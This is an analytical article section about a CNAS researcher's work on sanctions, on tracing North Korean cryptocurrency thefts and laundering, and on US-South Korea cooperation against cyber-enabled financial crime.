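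CNAS's June 2021 edition on Venezuela has some of the best evidence for their view. US sanctions made Venezuela more dependent on Russia, China and Iran, and it began using Iranian tankers to move oil and petrol. The United States had already sanctioned the tankers' Iranian owner, so it could do little more than sanction the crews, which CNAS thought would probably not stop the trade. CNAS also found that banks and aid organisations avoided even permitted dealings with Venezuela for fear of breaking the rules. But it blamed much of the country's economic crisis on mismanagement and corruption that predated the heaviest sanctions.

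Bartlett also argued in The National Interest that Biden should extend vaccine diplomacy to sanctioned states such as Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. In June 2021, the administration took the smaller step of authorising certain transactions with Venezuela for preventing, diagnosing and treating Covid-19, which removed a legal obstacle but didn't supply any vaccines.

These views are partly compatible with his calls for more designations. The Treasury can sanction North Korea's money launderers while the country receives vaccines, and sanctions on a few brokers do much less harm to ordinary people than sanctions on a whole oil industry. There is still some tension, because a Chinese broker who has lost access to dollars has less to fear from the next deal with North Korea, just as the Iranian tanker company had little to fear from helping Venezuela. Designations work best on helpers who still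 have legitimate business to protect. This favors sanctioning banks and telecommunications companies over more small front companies, but Beijing is also most likely to retaliate over the larger targets.

### Sanctions and export controls since 2022

The numbers from Bartlett's time are small compared with recent ones. The United States added 3,135 people and organisations to the SDN List in 2024, mostly because of the war in Ukraine. CNAS's review of 2025, by Eleanor Hume and Kyle Rutter, counts 1,764 additions, 442 in Biden's last weeks and 1,322 under Trump. CNAS now publishes its data for 2017 to 2025 alongside the review.

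Iran was the main target. Under Trump in 2025, the Treasury and State Department sanctioned 612 people and organisations for Iran-related reasons. Of these, 470 (about 77%) were not Iranian, and many were Chinese. This fits Bartlett and Jin's warning that sanctioned countries find partners elsewhere, although the number also reflects how hard US officials were looking for them.

Additions to the Entity List fell more sharply, from 523 in 2024 to 183 in 2025. More than half of the 2025 additions were Chinese. In September 2025 the Commerce Department tried to extend the restrictions much further with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically covered any company at least half owned by a listed company. The data firm WireScreen estimated that this could raise the number of Chinese companies and people affected from about 1,300 to more than 20,000.

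China responded with export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In October 2025, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both measures, and in November the Commerce Department delayed its rule for a year. CNAS had mainly considered in 2021 whether China could use its laws to shield companies from US pressure, but in 2025 China got a major US restriction suspended by threatening supplies that American industry needed.

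## Tracing stolen cryptocurrency, cooperation with South Korea, and departure from CNAS (2022 onward)

In 2020, Bartlett thought that North Korea's hackers found it harder to move stolen money than to steal it. His second report, *Following the Crypto*, which CNAS published on 16 February 2022, examines how they moved the money from three thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges, companies where customers buy, sell and store coins. TRM Labs, a company that sells blockchain analysis, traced the funds. The report's main finding is that the hackers laundered money more carefully between 2018 and 2020, but still put speed first and left traces that investigators could follow.

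### How investigators follow stolen coins

Bitcoin, Ethereum and most other cryptocurrencies record every transaction on a public ledger called a blockchain. It identifies people only by addresses, which are strings of letters and numbers. Anyone can create thousands of addresses, so the ledger shows where coins went but not who has them.

After a theft, investigators start at the address the coins left and follow each payment onward. They group addresses that seem to have the same owner. For example, when a single Bitcoin payment draws on five addresses, the payer normally controls all five. They then look for the owners' names in sources such as court filings, sanctions lists and exchanges' customer records. TRM Labs, in *Hidden Signals on the Blockchain* (2026), calls this combination "blockchain intelligence".

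The best time to act is when the coins reach an exchange that checks its customers' identities, because the exchange can freeze them and police can ask who owns the account. Once someone has swapped the coins for cash, investigators can no longer follow the money on the blockchain.

One way launderers slow investigators down is with a peel chain. Someone with 1,000 stolen coins might send 5 to an exchange and 995 to a new address, then repeat this with the remainder until nothing is left. This works partly because exchanges don't check a coin's whole history. In *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity*, a study for the London think tank RUSI, Owen and També (2026) found no official guidance on how many transfers back an exchange should look. Some exchanges set their automatic alerts to cover about five transfers, and look further when they suspect North Korea.

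A mixer pools coins from many users and pays them out to new addresses, so that outsiders can't easily match a withdrawal to a deposit. It works badly for anyone who deposits far more than the other users. If twenty people deposit one coin each and a thief deposits 2,000, almost every coin that comes out is the thief's.

### Gate.io, DragonEx and KuCoin

In April 2018, hackers stole nearly $230 million from the exchange Gate.io. According to TRM Labs' *Key Takeaways from the CNAS Report on North Korean Cyber Attacks*, they used automated scripts to split up the coins, recombine them at exchanges and send them to wallets linked to the Lazarus Group. The number of simultaneous transactions made the scripts obvious. This appears to be the theft behind the US case against two Chinese launderers that Bartlett described in 2020. According to Owen and També, the evidence in that case included doctored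 identity photographs, one launderer's accounts at nine Chinese banks and nearly $1.4 million in bitcoin converted into iTunes gift cards.

The DragonEx theft of March 2019 was much smaller, at just over $7 million. MIT Technology Review's *How the North Korean hackers behind WannaCry got away* (2020) describes it using research by Chainalysis, a competitor of TRM. The hackers invented a company that sold a cryptocurrency trading program, with a website and social media profiles for its staff. Someone at DragonEx accepted a free trial and downloaded malware onto a computer that held the keys to the exchange's wallets. The hackers then moved the coins through other exchanges and many wallets. They also used CoinJoin, a mixing technique that combines several people's bitcoin payments into one transaction. Nearly all the money reached cash-out services within 60 days. According to TRM Labs,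 the hackers took much less trouble to hide the stolen Ethereum than the bitcoin.

The laundering after the 2020 theft from KuCoin, worth about $280 million, was the most careful of the three. The hackers used three mixers, including Tornado Cash, and decentralised finance (DeFi) services, which let people swap or lend coins through software without a company. But they didn't use Tornado Cash features that would have hidden them better, probably because these carried a fee. Investigators could link the withdrawals to each other and, because the theft was so large, to KuCoin. The hackers also spread the money over different Bitcoin addresses but later combined it into "a handful of clusters", according to a passage of the CNAS report quoted in CryptoPotato's *North Korean Hackers Launder Crypto Using Sophisticated Techniques*.

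Bartlett's explanation, which he also gave in The Diplomat, is that the hackers have little fear of punishment. Only one North Korean had ever been extradited to the United States to face money laundering charges. The hackers so need to hide the coins only until they sell them. This would explain why they didn't pay the fee, and it means the traces they leave are often not really mistakes. It also limits what tracing can achieve, since identifying the thieves a year later doesn't recover the money.

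In *How to Follow North Korean Hackers*, an article for the online magazine Inkstick, Bartlett goes further and says that North Korea put most of its resources into the hacks rather than the laundering. The fake company in the DragonEx case fits this claim, but blockchain analysis can't establish the claim because it shows only what happened after the theft.

The evidence that the hackers always put speed first is mixed. Chainalysis found that before DragonEx the group typically left stolen coins alone for 12 to 18 months, which doesn't fit the rush after Gate.io. CryptoSlate's *North Korea's "Lazarus Group" becoming more sophisticated* reported a Chainalysis estimate that the group still held about $170 million in unlaundered coins in early 2022. Bartlett may also give the hackers too much credit for their improved laundering. Chainalysis's head of research, Kim Grauer, told MIT Technology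 Review that her team had seen a big increase in 2019 in ready-made laundering services that any criminal could use.

Three cases are too few to establish a trend, especially when one is about a fortieth the size of another. Investigators had also already traced all three thefts to North Korea, so the sample could not include any theft that the hackers hid too well for anyone to attribute.

TRM also benefits commercially from the conclusion that tracing works. It promoted the report with an article recommending blockchain tools to exchanges and with a panel, *Flash TRM Talks*, that included Bartlett and TRM investigator Nick Carlsen, a former FBI expert on North Korea. The transactions are public and US prosecutors brought a case over Gate.io, so TRM's commercial interest is not a reason to reject the tracing. But outsiders can't easily check how such companies decide who owns an address.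 Experts whom Owen and També interviewed were concerned about transparency and error rates.

### Thefts since the report

Bartlett expected North Korea to keep stealing cryptocurrency and to adapt its methods. Continued theft was a safe prediction, since Chainalysis had counted almost $400 million stolen in 2021 alone. For 2025 it counted about $2 billion, or 59% of all the cryptocurrency stolen that year (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*). TRM Labs puts North Korea's 2025 thefts at $1.92 billion and the worldwide total at $2.87 billion, compared with Chainalysis's worldwide total of over $3.4 billion.

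About three quarters of TRM's figure for North Korea comes from the theft of $1.46 billion from the Dubai exchange Bybit in February 2025. Without it, the year's total would be about $460 million, not much more than in 2021. But the growth doesn't depend on Bybit alone, since 38 North's *A Focus On "Cashing Out"* (2026) reports $1.34 billion stolen in 47 incidents in 2024.

In an even larger theft, on about 29 October 2026, hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI blamed North Korea two days later. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, gives the amount as over $6.3 billion, more than three times TRM's total for all of 2025. The thieves made thousands of apparently automated transactions over the next few days,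 much as they had after Gate.io.

Laundering methods have changed more than the scripts. Owen and També's study draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people from exchanges, banks and investigation companies, and on data from the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic. One of the companies they interviewed, ZeroShadow, found that 95% of the Bybit money went through decentralised services. A network of brokers and traders, many of them Chinese nationals working around the clock, then helped cash it out. They split the money into transactions of as little as $30,000 so they wouldn't lose much if an exchange froze one.

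Brokers sometimes buy the stolen coins from North Korea at a discount. This complicates blockchain analysis because investigators are then following the broker's money, which is often mixed with the proceeds of online scams. Elliptic tries to detect the handover from changes in transaction patterns, but can't be sure. Some brokers also pay in cash, which couriers can carry without using a bank.

The Bybit case partly supports Bartlett on speed. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* reports that the thieves laundered at least $160 million, about a tenth of the total, within 48 hours. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that they had cashed out all of it by September 2025, about seven months after the theft. Even in a hurry, they needed months to sell so much, so exchanges had time to freeze some of it.

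Launderers have also become more open about trying to recover frozen funds. One exchange told Owen and També that people linked to North Korea used to give up when it refused to release suspicious funds, but now send 50 to 70 complaints. Others complained on Telegram about frozen money, with transaction records tying it to the Bybit theft. This fits Bartlett's view that they don't much fear identification, although some complainants may be hired account holders who don't know whom they are working for. Owen and També warn that it is hard to tell North Koreans from their helpers.

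### Rules for exchanges and sanctions on brokers

One of Bartlett's eight recommendations was that US regulators close the gaps that let DeFi services avoid rules against money laundering. The Bybit case makes this look more urgent than it did in 2022. Closing the gaps is difficult, because a DeFi service may have no company behind it that could check customers' identities.

He also asked Congress to make exchanges tell the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency about any hack that might expose Americans' personal or financial information. He thought this would push exchanges to keep better records of their customers' identities. But many of the hacked exchanges are abroad. DragonEx and KuCoin were based in Singapore. Bybit, the target of the largest theft of 2025, doesn't offer services in the United States, so the law would probably not have applied to that theft.

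In the Inkstick article, Bartlett gave more legal detail than in 2020 for his proposal to sanction brokers and telecommunications companies. He named three existing sanctions programmes the Treasury could use, two of which it had already used against the Chinese launderers in the Gate.io case. He argued that sanctions on companies that provide North Korea's internet connections wouldn't hurt ordinary people, because only some officials and members of the elite are allowed to use the internet. He didn't discuss how China might respond to sanctions on one of its major telecommunications companies.

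The US government has since tried similar measures against laundering services. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that the Lazarus Group had used it to launder $455 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers*. The government later lifted those sanctions, and Sunha Bae worries in CSIS's *Deterrence Under Pressure* that this and other deregulation could make laundering easier.

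In May 2025 the Treasury took action against Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate whose payments business had received about $35 million from an earlier North Korean theft. TRM Labs found that money coming into that business fell to about $100 million a month by December, after a rule restricting Huione took effect. But much of the trade moved elsewhere. Xinbi, a rival marketplace, came back after losing its Telegram channels, and its daily inflows rose by about 90%. Sanctions on brokers can evidently close a service, but so far others have replaced it.

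Bartlett's remaining recommendations were less ambitious. He wanted a new Justice Department cryptocurrency team to research state-backed hackers, more intelligence sharing with Southeast Asian countries, and US pressure on foreign regulators to apply international rules on exchanges. He also advised exchanges to test their staff with mock phishing emails, which is sensible given how the hackers got into DragonEx. Finally, he proposed that the United States and South Korea investigate cryptocurrency crime together, which became the subject of his third report.

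### Working with South Korea

In May 2021, the United States and South Korea agreed to set up a joint cyber working group to cover ransomware and online sexual exploitation. The agreement didn't mention cryptocurrency, even though criminals use it to collect payment for both. Bartlett criticised this omission in *How to Strengthen South Korea-US Cooperation on Combatting Cyber-enabled Financial Crime*, published in The Diplomat in March 2022. It was the first of three planned articles from a year-long CNAS project. The Korea Foundation, a South Korean public diplomacy organisation, paid for the research.

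In the article he argues that US sanctions and export controls reach much further than South Korea's, while South Korean officials had experience that US officials lacked, having dealt with North Korean attacks on their banks and companies for almost a decade. But the two governments usually worked together only after an attack had succeeded.

The two countries also divide the work differently. In the United States, the FBI and the Justice Department typically handle these cases together. In South Korea, the police handle ordinary financial crime, but the National Intelligence Service (NIS), the country's spy agency, handles anything connected to North Korea. If nobody yet knows who is behind a ransomware attack, an American investigator may not know which South Korean agency to call.

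The full report, CNAS's *U.S.-ROK Strategy for Enhancing Cooperation* (2022), came out in English and Korean on 9 November. By then Presidents Biden and Yoon had renewed the commitment to a working group, with a new emphasis on cryptocurrency and North Korea. For this report, Bartlett interviewed officials and others involved in both countries. Besides the mismatched agencies, he identified two obstacles. South Korea's policy towards the North changes from one government to the next, and the United States and South Korea disagree about which state-backed hackers deserve the most attention and money.

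He proposed that they:

- set a research agenda for the group, starting with weaknesses in North Korea's methods that they could exploit;
- name the people from each agency who would take part;
- treat the group as a defence against financial cybercrime by any state, not only North Korea;
- publish joint advice for companies on social engineering, which means tricking people into giving hackers access;
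- recruit outside researchers and private analysts as advisers.

These proposals are inexpensive and mostly administrative. Naming the participants is probably the most useful, since it addresses the confusion over agencies, and the report's appendix already lists the relevant agencies in both countries. Adding other states might also help the group continue under a South Korean government that wants better relations with Pyongyang. None of the proposals would do much about the political changes.

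CNAS had previewed the findings at an online event on 9 August (*Virtual Event*, 2022). Bartlett moderated a discussion between Carlsen of TRM and Kim So Jeong of South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy. CNAS said that neither government had announced notable progress on the working group since the May summit.

The group began work that year, and in April 2023 the two countries adopted a cybersecurity framework in which they promised to "secure cryptocurrency and blockchain applications", according to FDD (2023). The promise is close to what Bartlett had asked for, although there is no evidence that he influenced it. The two countries also started a separate group with Japan in December 2023.

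The cooperation has since become less steady. In 2025, before South Korea's change of government, Bae reported that the two-country group had not met since its seventh meeting in September 2024. She blamed the gap on a reliance on trust between national leaders and wanted regular meetings that would continue whoever won elections. It is unclear whether the group has met again.

The group with Japan held its fifth meeting in June 2026 without the NIS, which Bartlett had identified as the agency responsible for North Korean cases. The United States had asked to exclude the agency, reportedly because a South Korean minister had spoken publicly about a North Korean uranium enrichment site, according to The Korea Times' *NIS excluded from June meeting with US, Japan* (2026). The NIS called the dispute a past misunderstanding and said it was working closely with the Americans. In October the South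 Korean ambassador in Washington reported progress on sharing intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korean envoy says progress made in intelligence cooperation with US* (2026).

After the Binance theft, the US State Department urged governments to work together and called coordinated sanctions "a strong tool". South Korea's foreign ministry was still considering its own cyber sanctions, and a unification ministry official said the facts of the theft were not yet fully clear. The State Department didn't directly answer when asked whether it had shared its findings with Seoul, according to The Korea Herald's *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). Four years after Bartlett's paper, the two governments had no visible joint response to the theft, the largest on record.

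### Award, promotion and departure

Bartlett was also a member of the North Korea Cyber Working Group at Harvard's Belfer Center, according to his CNAS staff page, which does not give dates.

His Inkstick article, which CNAS (2022) dates to 25 March 2022, describes him as a research assistant. He was a research associate by 16 June, when CNAS (2022) announced that he had won its Bacevich Award. CNAS gives the award each year to an emerging leader, in memory of Andrew Bacevich Jr., a US Army lieutenant who died in the Iraq war. Its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, called Bartlett's research projects "exemplary", though this was praise from his employer, not an independent assessment.

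He was still an associate at the August event, but CNAS (2022) called him a "former research associate" when it released the South Korea paper on 9 November, so he probably left between those dates. His CNAS page lists no later employer, and his later positions are unconfirmed.
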